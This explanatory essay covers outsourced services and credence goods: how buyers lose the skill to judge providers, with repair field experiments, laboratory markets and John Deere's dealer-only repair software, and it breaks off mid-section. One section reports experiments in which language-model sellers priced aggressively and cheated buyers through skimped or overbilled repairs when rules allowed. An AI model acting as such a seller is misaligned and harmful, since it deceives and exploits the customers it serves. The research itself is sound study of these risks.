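# Outsourced autonomy and the buyer's ability to judge it

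## How owners judge the services they buy, and how that ability can fade

Outsourced autonomy is the practice of buying, from an outside provider, a machine or software service that makes operating decisions the owner used to make. For example, one factory that runs its tools on compressed air might own its compressor, and its mechanic changes the filters, listens to the bearings and sets the pressure. Another factory might pay a provider for each cubic metre of air. The provider owns the compressor, and the provider's software sets the pressure and schedules the maintenance. This saves the second factory a good deal of trouble, but its staff no longer see the daily evidence a mechanic uses to judge whether a compressor is running well. After some years, the factory may have nobody left who could interpret that evidence if it became available again.

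Economists treat the second factory's position as a principal-agent problem. A principal has an agent do work for it, and the problem arises because the agent has its own interests and usually knows more about the job. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, apply the idea to AI systems and add that software with no hidden agenda can still serve its user badly if its designers specified its objective poorly. Because "agent" also means a kind of AI software, "buyer" and "provider" are less confusing terms.

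### Services that buyers cannot judge even afterwards

Buyers can judge most purchases either before paying or after use. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give the textbook examples of clothes, which a shopper can inspect in the store, and wine, which a drinker can judge after opening the bottle. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which are services whose buyers cannot tell, even afterwards, whether they got what they needed. Repairs are the typical case.

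Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, use a model with four outcomes to organise the whole field. A car has either a minor fault or a major one. Only the mechanic can diagnose it, and he then does either a cheap repair or an expensive one. The expensive repair cures both faults, while the cheap repair cures only the minor one. The car therefore runs again in three of the four cases, and a driver whose car runs cannot tell from that which repair it needed. The driver discovers a wrong repair only when the fault was major and the mechanic did the cheap repair.

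Three kinds of abuse follow. Undertreatment means doing less than the buyer needs, as when the air provider skips filter changes and lets oil seep into the line. Overtreatment means doing more than the buyer needs, as when the provider runs the compressor at a higher pressure than the tools require, so that more air leaks away and metered use rises. Overcharging means billing for work not done. Which of these a buyer should worry about depends on what they can check. If the customer pays only when the car runs but cannot see the repair, Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a dishonest garage will do the small job and bill for the large one, because doing the large job would cost it more without earning it more. If the customer can see the repair but cannot tell whether the car needed it, the garage will do the large job whenever that earns it more.

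Their article opens with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. Each way this advice can fail shows something different that a buyer needs. The first is records, meaning data on what the provider did, which here is the old part. The second is the skill to interpret them, such as being able to tell whether the part is an oil filter or an air filter and whether it is worn out. The third is a comparison, meaning evidence of what would have happened otherwise. In some repair trades, the chamber of commerce publishes standard working times, so a customer can compare the hours billed with the usual hours for that job. A factory buying air would want the pressure log, someone who can read it, and some idea of what the same air would have cost under different management.

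Providers may act differently when the buyer is skilled. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The difference is suggestive, though doctors may also differ from other people in their health and in how willing they are to have surgery.

### What doing the work teaches

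The most general argument that practice produces judgement comes from management research. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue that a firm's ability to recognise the value of new external information, take it in and apply it depends largely on what the firm already knows about related things. They call this ability absorptive capacity. Part of their support comes from psychology. For instance, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they better understood what the concepts were for.

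Firms mostly acquire this capacity as a by-product of doing their own research and running their own production. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm can simply buy it later by hiring staff or consultants, because much of the relevant knowledge concerns the firm's own routines and needs, which newcomers take a long time to learn. In the extreme case, which they call lockout, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field no longer understands the signals that would show it what it is missing. It therefore sees no reason to start again, and catching up gets harder every year. If the same applies to the air factory, the buyer would not notice the loss of this capacity. That is an inference, because Cohen and Levinthal were explaining innovation and research spending and did not test whether firms become worse at supervising suppliers.

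*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plant operators who had once controlled the process by hand and now supervised a computer doing it, stepping in when something went wrong. Manual skill deteriorates without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now be an inexperienced one, and may set the process oscillating when taking over. The knowledge needed for diagnosis develops only through use and feedback, and people retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the day relied on former manual operators, "riding on their skills", and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

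Watching a process is a poor substitute for running it. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Plants tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, so a complete log doesn't show that the operator was paying attention. A deeper problem is that operators are asked to check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than they do. They can judge at some general level whether its decisions look acceptable, but they cannot verify them in real time. Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, where managers would dismiss that idea, practice on a simulator. Plants whose automation hardly ever fails may need to spend the most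 on training.

*Ironies of Automation* is a brief argument based on earlier studies, and it does not estimate how fast the skill fades. Its reasoning has nonetheless been widely used, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends it to people who supervise AI agents.

Bainbridge's operators and their computer were in the same company. The richest material on what happens when work leaves the company altogether comes from information technology, where outsourcing took off after Kodak handed over its IT in 1989. Singh and Zack (2006), in *Information Technology Outsourcing*, start from the same premise as Cohen and Levinthal, that an organisation learns about an activity by performing it. A firm that outsources an activity therefore also hands over the future learning. Standard comparisons of the cost of making and buying omit this lost learning and the cost of bringing the knowledge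 back.

Feeny and Willcocks (1998), in *Core IS Capabilities for Exploiting Information Technology* (MIT Sloan Management Review), drew on interviews in sixty-one organisations and on case studies of outsourcing to identify nine capabilities that a firm should keep even when it outsources most of its IT work. These include informed buying (choosing vendors and leading the contracting), contract monitoring (holding vendors to account against the contract and the wider market) and architecture planning (deciding what the technical platform should look like). Feeny and Willcocks found that contract monitoring takes technical skill, substantial experience in the field and many people. One manager in the defence industry reported sixteen staff working on contracts in a single business unit, six of them on monitoring alone.

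In their research, a new chief executive at an energy utility discovered that the predecessor had outsourced the entire IT function, and had to hire someone to recreate enough of it in-house to keep the company's options open. UMSL's *Feeny & Willcocks*, a university teaching page on the nine capabilities, quotes a contract administrator whose organisation let most of its technical architects go and then had to rebuild the expertise. But a car manufacturer in the same research had outsourced most of its IT for many years and still negotiated with its suppliers from a position of strength, because it kept its own architecture planners. A supplier will not hurry to move a client to a cheaper platform unless the move raises the supplier's own profit, and a client without planners will not know that the cheaper platform exists.

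*Outsourcing is long-term loss for short-term gain, says study* summarises a later study that Willcocks led with LogicaCMG, an IT consultancy. The study found that firms under-invest in these retained capabilities to save money, and can then lose control, receive inadequate service and have to renegotiate constantly. None of this research includes a control group. It shows that firms do lose the ability to judge a supplier and sometimes pay to get it back, but not how often this happens.

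In a few industries, the law requires buyers to keep the ability to judge the services they buy. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), expects every licensed site to be an "intelligent customer". ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this as the ability to understand where and when the site needs work, specify it, set suitable standards, supervise it, and evaluate and accept the result. According to the guide, decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to several events, including the 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion. The operator does not have to do the work itself, and even the intelligent-customer role can be filled by contractors, provided they are embedded in the operator's organisation and work under its arrangements.

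### Why a buyer may not need the craft

In most trade, the seller knows much more than the buyer, and it mostly goes well. As late as 1966, the US Naval Academy ran its own facility to produce milk for its midshipmen. Singh and Zack use this example to show how ideas about what an organisation should do for itself change over time. It would be hard to argue that the academy became a worse judge of milk when it began buying from a dairy.

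Owners outsource to get specialisation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Costs of IT Outsourcing* says that an IT vendor with many clients can run more powerful equipment, bargain harder with hardware makers, and employ specialists in problems that each client meets only once, while an in-house department often lags behind the technology. On this view the factory's mechanic was never much of a judge, because he knew only one compressor well, while the provider sees hundreds. The article also reports a survey of fifty companies in which about 14 per cent of outsourcing operations counted as failures. Most of the operations therefore did not fail in the companies' eyes, but this is weaker evidence than it looks if the companies had lost the ability to judge.

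Dulleck and Kerschbamer proved how far ignorance can be harmless. In their model the provider serves every customer honestly if customers are alike, if whoever diagnoses the fault also repairs it, and if at least one of two protections is in place: the customer can verify which repair the mechanic did, or the law makes the mechanic liable for a repair too small for the fault. When the customer can verify the repair, prices do the rest. A garage that earns more on a new engine than on an oil change will sell engines, and customers can see that from the price list. The garage therefore does best by posting the same margin on both. If P and C are the price and cost of the large repair, and p and c those of the small one, the condition is

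P − C = p − c

and a garage that meets it has nothing to gain from a false diagnosis. The customer needs no knowledge of engines. The customer does need to know the garage's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer themselves call a very strong assumption.

Second opinions can also discourage mechanics from exaggerating faults. Suppose drivers cannot see which repair they got, but the mechanic is liable if the car still fails. If enough garages compete, some will specialise in minor repairs. These garages have no reason to exaggerate a fault, because they would lose the job to another garage. Drivers go on to a full-service dealer when the specialist diagnoses a major fault. This arrangement pays as long as a diagnosis costs less than the difference in cost between the two repairs multiplied by the chance that the fault is minor. Taxis show how inexpensive such safeguards can be. The meter records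 the ride and payment on arrival guarantees delivery, so a stranger in town has only a detour to fear. A fixed fare removes that risk on airport trips.

Other protections are less reliable. A warranty has to run for a long time to protect against a skimped repair, but in that time the machine may fail for unrelated reasons, or its owner may stop looking after it because someone else will pay. Reputation restrains a provider who wants the customer to come back, though Dulleck and Kerschbamer point to models in which pursuing a good reputation makes matters worse. Experiments can test how well each of these protections restrains real sellers.

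Finally, some tasks require almost no judgment from the buyer. Tomašev and colleagues treat verifiability as a property of the task. A buyer can delegate a mathematical proof or formally verified code to a party it does not trust, because a machine can check the result. Open-ended research requires either a trusted provider or costly supervision. Compressed air lies somewhere between the two, because a gauge shows the buyer the pressure but not whether it was worth the price.

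The two sides disagree mainly about whether people can judge work they don't do themselves, and less about the facts. The optimistic case relies on verification, which itself takes skill. A driver who cannot tell an oil filter from an air filter cannot verify anything by looking in the trunk, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that only some customers have the expertise. The pessimistic case is weak because it assumes that the buyer has to be the one who can read the records. Feeny and Willcocks suggest that a small business could hire an outside architect with no tie to its supplier. But that person must have learned the trade somewhere, which is harder if everyone in an industry buys from the same few providers.

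### An illustration with invented numbers

A small calculation with made-up numbers shows how a slow loss of skill can produce a sudden change in service, and what an outside tester can do about it.

Suppose the air provider gains 10 each year by skipping maintenance but loses 50, through penalties and lost business, if the factory catches it. If d is the chance of detection, the provider's expected gain from cheating is 10 − 50d, which is positive only when d is below 0.2. At the start, the factory still has its experienced mechanic and d is 0.5. If the factory doesn't keep in practice, d falls by a fifth each year. Hiring an outside tester keeps d from falling below 0.3.

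| Years without practice | Detection, factory alone | Expected gain from cheating | Detection, with tester | Expected gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −15.0 | 0.500 | −15.0 |
| 1 | 0.400 | −10.0 | 0.400 | −10.0 |
| 2 | 0.320 | −6.0 | 0.320 | −6.0 |
| 3 | 0.256 | −2.8 | 0.300 | −5.0 |
| 4 | 0.205 | −0.2 | 0.300 | −5.0 |
| 5 | 0.164 | +1.8 | 0.300 | −5.0 |

For four years the factory gets honest service, and its managers could reasonably conclude that they never needed the mechanic. In the fifth year, without any visible change, cheating becomes profitable for the service provider. The good record of the first four years was no evidence about the fifth, because it depended on the factory's ability to judge the service, which was fading.

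With the tester, the provider never gains by cheating, even if the factory's own skill falls to zero. The tester's detection rate only has to stay reliably above 0.2, which is less than the 0.5 at which the old mechanic began. A stiffer penalty also helps, but in this example it mostly delays the problem. If the provider loses 100 when caught, the threshold drops to 0.1, and the factory alone falls below it in the eighth year. Under the original penalty, a tester with a detection rate of 0.3 no longer deters the provider once skipping maintenance is worth more than 15 a year.

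The least certain assumption is that skill declines steadily by a fifth each year. If it declines by a tenth a year instead, cheating does not become profitable until the ninth year, by which time the factory may have replaced the contract or the compressor. Another assumption is that the provider cares only about money, which is unfair to many providers.

### Telling lost skill from withheld information

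In that example the factory's detection rate fell because its mechanic was out of practice. It could have fallen in exactly the same way if the provider had gradually closed off the compressor's logs. A buyer can easily have both problems at once. Communications of the ACM's *Vendor*, an opinion column by someone who had worked alongside software contractors, describes vendors who take over a client's project tracking, so that the client sees only what the vendor wants it to see. It also describes clients who outsource their entry-level programming and then have no way to grow senior staff. Access to the tracking data would solve the first problem, but it wouldn't help those clients grow senior staff.

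The buyer can separate the causes by giving its staff the complete records, with some faults planted in them, and counting how many the staff find. If they find as many as they did before the outsourcing, they kept their skill and the provider had been withholding information. If they miss faults that mechanics who still practise find in the same records, the staff lack skill. If the practising mechanics miss them too, either the records are inadequate or they lack a comparison. For example, even an experienced mechanic cannot tell how much energy the compressor would have used at a lower pressure if nobody ever ran it at one.

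A buyer who lacks the skill to judge a service may never have had it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of an ability a person once had, shown by a decline on assessments that earlier demonstrated competence. Showing such a decline requires a test from before the outsourcing, which buyers seldom have. The test should also measure what the person can do without the service. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the early gains from delegating to AI can give way to losses from forgone practice. It estimates skill from separate or randomly assigned probe tasks, so that the quality of the AI's output is not mistaken for the user's competence.

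Even a clear decline may not mean that individuals have lost skill. The new compressor may be harder to understand than the old one, so the people tested should be compared with mechanics who kept working on the new model. A company can also lose its skill suddenly if the people who had it leave. Testing the same people at both dates would show whether that happened.

Withholding records can also cause the buyer to lose the ability to judge the service. Staff who never see the logs get no practice at reading them, so if the provider opened all its records after a few years, the buyer's judgement might hardly improve. A single test on the day the records were opened would suggest that the staff lacked skill. Repeating the test some months later, once the staff had worked with the logs, would show whether lack of access had been the underlying cause.

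## What repairers do when customers cannot judge the work

Planted faults can test a provider as well as a buyer's staff. An economist who breaks a machine himself and takes it in for repair knows what is wrong with it, so he can compare the bill with the repair it needed. Much of the evidence on how sellers treat ignorant customers comes from such undercover visits and from laboratory games that simulate the same situation.

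### Undercover visits to garages

Schneider (2012), in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, used a test car to see how garages treat motorists who know less than the mechanic. According to Managerial Econ's blog note on the experiment, *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012), he visited 40 garages with a second-hand Subaru. Each time, he first loosened the cable on the battery and let out some of the coolant. Following a memorised script, he told every garage that he had recently bought the car, that it had failed to start a few times, and that he wanted a thorough inspection.

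Mechanics at only 27 of the 40 garages mentioned the battery cable, although the car's starting trouble pointed to it. Only 11 mentioned the low coolant, which can ruin an engine. Ten recommended costly repairs that the car clearly did not need, such as a new battery or starter motor. Carelessness seems more likely than greed to explain the missed coolant, because a garage that overlooks it also loses a chance to charge for something.

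The Automobile Protection Association, a Canadian consumer group, used the same battery-cable trick at 19 randomly selected shops in Calgary. According to CTV News' *Garages fail battery test*, six shops found and tightened the cable. Another six made unnecessary repairs and charged for them.

Schneider also tested whether the prospect of repeat business makes garages behave better. On some visits he was new in town and looking for a reliable garage, and on others he was about to leave town. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, report that the prospect of repeat business had no detectable effect on the repairs. But the diagnosis fee was about 37 per cent lower when he might come back. Customers can easily compare this fee between garages, and Schneider interprets the result as garages competing for his custom on the fee instead of the quality of the work.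 His sample of garages was small, so he could have missed a modest improvement in the repairs.

Repeat custom influences firms more when customers can see the result they care about. Hubbard (2001) found in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* that California drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to a vehicle emission inspection firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. These drivers were rewarding firms for a pass, whether or not the inspection was accurate.

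Schneider had no well-informed customer to compare himself with, so his visits show that service was poor but not that the customer's ignorance caused it. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods – a Survey of Recent Lab and Field Experiments*, describe an experiment with Athens taxis that did make this comparison. Three undercover passengers took taxis from the same stand to the same destination at almost the same time. The first named the destination in Greek. The second also spoke Greek but added that he did not know the city, and the third said the same in English. All of them carried GPS loggers, and the researchers collected data on 348 rides.

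Drivers took longer detours with both kinds of stranger than with the local. They overcharged the English speakers in 23 per cent of rides, for instance by applying the wrong tariff, but the Greek speakers in only 6 per cent. Taxi fares are the same all over Greece, so a Greek from another town would probably know the tariff but not the route. Drivers seem to have cheated each passenger mainly on what that passenger did not know. The researchers concede that some drivers may have been more willing to cheat foreigners. Still, 77 per cent of the foreigners paid the correct fare for their route, even though the driver had no reason to expect to see them again.

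### Customers who bring their own diagnosis

If looking ignorant costs customers money, it seems sensible for them to read up on the problem first. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested this on computer repair shops in five German cities. They bought 12 identical working laptops and pushed the memory modules slightly out of their slots, which makes a laptop beep and show a black screen. A web page that decodes the beeps lists the memory as the first possible cause and the main board as the second. A technician who opens the case sees the loose modules straight away and can push them back in without new parts.

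Each shop received one of five emails before a helper dropped off the laptop. One gave no hint of the cause. Two included a guess from the internet, either the right one (the memory) or a wrong one (the main board). The other two included no diagnosis but approved the repair if it cost less than a set limit, which was €50 in one email and €200 in the other. These limits roughly matched what the right and the wrong diagnosis would imply, respectively. The helpers did not know which email the shop had received. Of the 119 shops, 117 did some work.

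Customers who said nothing about the cause paid €38 on average. Those who guessed right paid €45 and those with the €50 limit paid €47, and neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. A wrong guess raised the average to €67, or to €84.50 including a single bill of €450. The €200 limit raised it to €87. In the wrong-guess and €200-limit groups, 10 of 46 shops claimed to have done work unrelated to the fault, compared with 5 of 71 in the other three groups.

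Kerschbamer and colleagues asked 30 repair shops whether a wrong guess would add to the repair time, since an honest shop might charge more if the guess sent its technician looking in the wrong place. Twenty-six answered that it would add little or no time. The average bill under the €200 limit was less than half the limit, so shops did not simply charge whatever the customer had offered to pay. The €50 limit gave customers little protection, because about a third of the shops that received it charged more than €50.

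In this market, then, customers could expect to pay more if they passed on an uncertain diagnosis than if they said nothing. A customer who finds two possible causes on a web page cannot tell which is right, and even passing on the right one saved no money. If the guess were right half the time, customers who passed it on would pay about €56 on average, against €38 for those who kept quiet. A plausible reason is that the shop can tell from a vague guess which story the customer will believe, and the customer still cannot check it. Similarly, Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer found in *Repairing the Damage* that car repair shops quoted higher prices to callers who mentioned a higher expected price.

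Better knowledge does seem to help. Kerschbamer and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which prices were about 40 per cent higher when customers said they had no idea what was wrong than when they asked the shop to replace a specific part. Customers who named the part knew enough to specify the job, which takes more knowledge than having a theory about the fault. The laptop fault was also unusually simple. A correct hint might save a substantial amount when a fault takes hours to find, and the laptop experiment's sample was too small to rule out a small saving.

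In a related German experiment with a harder fault, telling the shop that another expert had already looked at the computer neither lowered the price nor made a successful repair more likely. Online ratings were more useful. Kerschbamer and colleagues took the same loose-memory laptops to 58 shops in Berlin. Shops with below-median ratings charged €60 on average, while those with above-median ratings charged €43. This is a little surprising, because the reviewers couldn't judge the repairs either. Their ratings depended mostly on whether the staff were friendly and whether the computer worked afterwards, but friendlier shops apparently also charged more honestly. The reviews have to be genuine, though. Favourable reviews that Yelp had filtered out as less reliable went with higher prices.

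### Which protections work when the buyer stays ignorant

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter switched liability law on and off in a laboratory, which researchers can't do in a real city. They recruited 936 students and paid them according to how well they traded. The students played in groups of four sellers and four buyers for 16 rounds. The game followed the model of the car with a minor or a major fault, each now equally likely. Solving the problem was worth 10 points to the buyer. The small repair cost the seller 2 points and the large one 6. Sellers posted a price for each repair, and buyers then decided whether to trade. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points.

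The experiment tested all 16 combinations of four protections. Liability forced the seller to solve the problem, and verifiability forced the seller to charge for the repair actually done. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but could not see how other buyers had fared. With competition, buyers chose among the four sellers instead of having one assigned at random.

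Without any protection, a selfish seller does the small repair every time and charges the higher price, P. Since the small repair works only half the time, the buyer can expect

0.5 × 10 − P = 5 − P

Prices were whole numbers, so this beats the 1.6 points for staying out only if P is 3 or less. At a price of 3 the seller earns 1 point, which is also less than 1.6, so nobody should trade. Theory predicts that adding either liability or verifiability solves the problem completely, but the students' results were quite different. The table gives buyers' average earnings in points per round. Buyers who averaged less than 1.6 would have done better by staying out of the market.

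| Rule | Assigned seller | Assigned seller, with reputation | Choice of seller | Choice of seller, with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.21 | 0.94 |
| Verifiability | 1.06 | 1.53 | 2.18 | 2.59 |
| Liability | 2.12 | 2.24 | 4.56 | 4.71 |
| Both | 2.37 | 2.37 | 4.51 | 4.49 |

Liability protected ignorant buyers in every version of the market. When sellers were assigned to buyers, it raised the share of possible trades that took place from 45 to 82 per cent, and the share of possible gains that buyers and sellers jointly achieved from 18 to 84 per cent. Sellers still billed a small repair as a large one in three quarters of the cases where they could, but the two prices were usually close, so the overcharging cost buyers little.

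Verifiability alone made almost no difference. Sellers gave the small repair to 60 per cent of the buyers who needed the large one. Only about 4 per cent of their price lists had equal margins on the two repairs, which would have removed the reason to cheat. The most common prices were 6 for the small repair and 8 for the large one, which left the seller 4 points on the small repair and only 2 on the large one. A buyer who worked out these margins would have expected the small repair.

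Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter concluded that verifiability is "practically of no help", and acknowledged the irony that two of them had earlier recommended having the old part put in the trunk. Kerschbamer and Sutter also point out that the garage can put an old part from someone else's car in the trunk.

Competition cut prices and helped buyers most when sellers were also liable. Without liability or verifiability, it didn't stop undertreatment, which affected 73 per cent of buyers who needed a large repair, compared with 53 per cent when sellers were assigned. In the market without other protections, reputation raised trade from 45 to 63 per cent while undertreatment stayed about the same, so it may have hurt buyers by leading more of them to trust sellers who were no more trustworthy. Part of the reason may be that honest and dishonest sellers both fix minor problems, so a buyer with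 a minor problem learns nothing about the seller's honesty.

The players were students, but Kerschbamer and Sutter report that 96 professional car mechanics reacted to liability and verifiability in much the same way. The mechanics did more unnecessary large repairs at first, perhaps out of professional habit. Among the student sellers with no rules to restrain them, 27 per cent still provided the right repair in all 16 rounds.

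The result for liability depends on the software, which did not allow a liable seller to undertreat. A real law only penalises undertreatment that somebody detects and can prove, which is easy when a car won't start and hard when a compressor is wearing out two years early. Outside the laboratory, liability therefore protects an ignorant buyer only against failures that are obvious or that someone more skilled can prove for the buyer.

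### Language models as sellers and buyers

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) replaced the students with large language models in a single-round version of the same market, with four sellers competing for four buyers. Sellers without customers earned nothing in this version, so theory predicts some trade even without protections. Sellers should cut the price to 3, and buyers who expect only the small repair should accept, because they still earn 2 points on average.

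When models played both sides without liability, no trades took place. The seller models priced aggressively and set out to cheat, and the buyer models stayed away. Human buyers were also less willing to approach model sellers than human ones when there was no liability. Model sellers still earned substantially more than human sellers, at the buyers' expense, so a business has a reason to use them even if its customers are worse off.

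In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both buyer and seller and varied the seller's instructions. They gave some sellers no objective and told others to pursue their own profit, to avoid unequal outcomes, or to care about the total gains of buyer and seller. They simulated 50 single-round markets for each combination of rules and instructions. Without liability, only the sellers told to care about total gains consistently attracted buyers, and they did so by charging ruinously low prices. Sellers with no objective behaved much like those pursuing profit and cheated when the rules let them. A business that deploys such a model without thinking about its objective may therefore get a dishonest seller.

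When dealing was repeated over 16 rounds, prices fell and buyers returned, with a large majority eventually trading in every version, but sellers with no objective or a selfish one kept cheating. Sellers instructed to avoid inequality almost never undertreated, but they did more unnecessary large repairs. Letting buyers recognise individual sellers had small and inconsistent effects, and verifiability worked no better than having no rules. The buyer models responded to the low prices and ignored the margins, even though GPT-5.1 had answered all the questions about the rules correctly. Later models may do better, but understanding the rules evidently did not ensure that the buyer took the seller's incentives into account.

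Instructions helped buyers most when buyers could see them. In another of Erlei's experiments, human sellers could hand their decisions to a model and choose its objective. The two most popular choices were total gains and self-interest. When buyers could see the choice, they went to the sellers who had chosen total gains, and the market did better than one with only human traders. When the choice was hidden, the improvement disappeared. The experimenter guaranteed that the displayed objective was the real one. A customer of a real company would need someone to verify that, and Erlei suggests that regulation may be needed to make such disclosures credible.

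### From single repairs to long contracts

A factory that buys compressed air for ten years has more money at stake than a man with a broken laptop, so it can afford an outside tester. It can also write its own liability clause, and it sees years of results instead of a single repair. The provider has much more to lose than a garage hoping for another visit, so the weak effects of reputation in these experiments may understate the effect that the prospect of a contract renewal can have.

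Other differences favour the provider. The students with a choice of seller could pick a new one every round, whereas providers compete for the factory's business mostly when it signs the contract. In a company, the person who deals with the provider usually isn't the one who pays. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that Athens taxi drivers overcharged 37 per cent of passengers who said they would be reimbursed, compared with 20 per cent of the others. In an Austrian experiment, computer repair bills were more than 80 per cent higher when the shop knew that an insurer would pay.

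The experimenters also set the buyer's ignorance in advance. They measured what buyers lose when they cannot judge a repair, but did not test whether years of outsourcing cause that inability.

The risk to the customer also depends on how the repairer is paid. A garage that charges by the job can gain from unnecessary work, as many of these repairers did. A provider on a flat annual fee gains nothing from extra repairs and saves money by skipping necessary ones, so undertreatment is the main danger in many service contracts. Undertreatment also caused most of the harm in the students' market, and buyers see little sign of it while the machine is still running.

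## John Deere tractors: farmers without the diagnostic software

Unlike the uninformed customers in these experiments, many farmers know a lot about repair. They have fixed their own machines for generations, and some used to work as dealer technicians. Their trouble with John Deere tractors began when repairs started to require software that the manufacturer gave only to its dealers.

Deere & Company is the largest maker of agricultural equipment in the United States. The fullest account of its repair software is the *Amended Complaint* (2025), in which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and five states accused Deere of monopolising repairs. The complaint presents only one side's case, though it quotes many of Deere's internal documents. Deere settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

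### From a failed sensor to a working tractor

A large tractor can have more than 20 electronic control units, which are small computers that each monitor or run some part of the machine. Suppose a sensor fails in the tank of diesel exhaust fluid, which the tractor sprays into its exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. The repair then goes roughly like this:

1. The engine's control unit receives an abnormal reading, stores a fault code and shows the code in the cab.
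2. Because an engine without this fluid pollutes more, the control unit cuts its power. The tractor may end up in "limp mode" or stop altogether.
3. A mechanic looks for the cause. The tank may be empty, the sensor or a wire may be broken, or the software may have a bug. The mechanic works through the troubleshooting steps in the manual, tests the wiring and checks whether Deere's engineers already know of the problem.
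4. The mechanic fits a new sensor.
5. New control units, and some of the sensors and valves connected to them, don't work properly until the mechanic installs Deere's software on them. The mechanic enters the tractor's serial number and downloads what Deere calls a payload file, which pairs the part with that particular tractor.
6. The mechanic calibrates the part if necessary, clears the code and checks that the fault has gone.

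An owner could always read the fault code in the cab and fit the new part, but needed a dealer to pair it with the tractor. Owners also needed a dealer to run some of the tests and calibrations, to see the engineers' notes on known problems and, in some cases, to get the tractor out of limp mode.

A farmer could need the dealer even when nothing on the tractor had broken. *Service Obstructor* (O'Reilly, 2023), a study for the consumer group U.S. PIRG, describes a Maryland farmer whose nephew let a tractor run out of exhaust fluid. The tractor cut its power, as designed, and the nephew refilled the tank, but it would not start again until a dealer's mechanic cleared the error code. The farmer paid $500 to haul the tractor to the dealership and went without it for two or three days.

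### Two versions of the same program

Deere's dealers have used a program called Service ADVISOR since about 1999. In 2017 Deere released a reduced version for farm machinery owners, Customer Service ADVISOR, and left the dealers to sell it. The dealers did little to promote it, apparently because they feared losing repair work, and in 2022 Deere began selling it on its own website. It cost $3,160 for the first year, plus $1,377 for the kit that connects a computer to the machine (John Deere, 2022).

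In February 2023, O'Reilly and other repair advocates plugged two laptops into one farmer's tractor, one running the dealer's version of the diagnostic software and the other running the customer's. The table combines their findings with the FTC's description of the two programs.

| Task | Owner's version | Dealer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Read a fault code | Yes, but sometimes without the description | Yes, with the description |
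| Find the troubleshooting steps | By searching the manual | By clicking on the code |
| Look up Deere's solutions to known problems | No | Yes |
| Run tests and calibrations | Some | All |
| Install software on a new control unit | No | Yes |

Searching the manual was slower than it sounds. A search for one engine code returned three pages with the same number and description. The first contained very little, the second listed wiring locations, and only the third had the full troubleshooting sequence.

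A group that campaigns for repair laws ran this test on a single tractor, and O'Reilly chose functions that would illustrate the difficulties an owner might have. Deere's own descriptions still confirm the main gaps. In a passage O'Reilly quotes, the company's magazine described the customer version as very similar to the dealers' version, except for software updates, remote functions and the engineers' solutions.

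### Disputing a diagnosis without seeing it

One code on the test tractor concerned the exhaust fluid. The dealer's screen included an explanation that the fluid-level signal was slightly low, while the owner's screen showed the code without it. If a dealer then proposed a new sensor, an owner who had seen the explanation could check the tank and ask whether a refill would do. An owner who had seen only the code could pay or refuse, but would have no grounds for disputing the diagnosis.

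That case is hypothetical. The FTC complained of high prices and delays, and did not accuse dealers of inventing faults. But the owner is in a similar position to the motorist who never sees the old part, even if the owner would know how to judge it.

Owners often couldn't tell whether they needed a dealer. The FTC examined 14 families of equipment and identified 2,958 fault codes that only a dealer could resolve. Only 185, or 6 per cent, came with a message to contact one. A Deere witness stated that the company kept no list of the codes a customer could resolve, and that compiling one would take engineers sixteen hours for each model. Some owners therefore took their machines to a dealer for repairs that did not require one. Others started a job, or hired an independent mechanic, and found out later that they had to call the dealer anyway. Since mechanics commonly do several repairs in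 one visit, a single dealer-only repair could bring the dealer the other repairs as well.

Second opinions were hard to get for the same reason. Independent mechanics are almost always cheaper than dealers, who charged about $130 to $200 an hour in 2024, but an independent without the full software cannot confirm or contradict a diagnosis that depends on it. The owner could ask another Deere dealer, but dealers mostly serve customers within 30 to 60 miles, and their contracts all oblige them to "actively and aggressively promote" Deere's parts. Deere also had a reason to want dealers to do the work, because once a tractor was at the dealer's, as one executive put it, "we can control the parts".

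Farmers cannot easily avoid these problems by choosing a tractor that is cheap to repair, because repairs depend on weather and field conditions, and Deere did not consistently share the cost data it had. Deere expects a combine harvester to last 17 years on average, so a wrong choice affects the buyer for a long time.

### Deere's emissions and safety arguments

Deere's main defence was that the Clean Air Act requires a manufacturer to make sure its engines meet emission limits throughout their useful life. According to the 2022 fact sheet, Deere blocked some engine tests and calibrations for this reason, and let only dealers do reprogramming, because reprogramming gives access to software that protects environmental and safety features. The concern is reasonable in principle, since an owner who could cancel every emissions shutdown might run a tractor for years without repairing its exhaust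 system.

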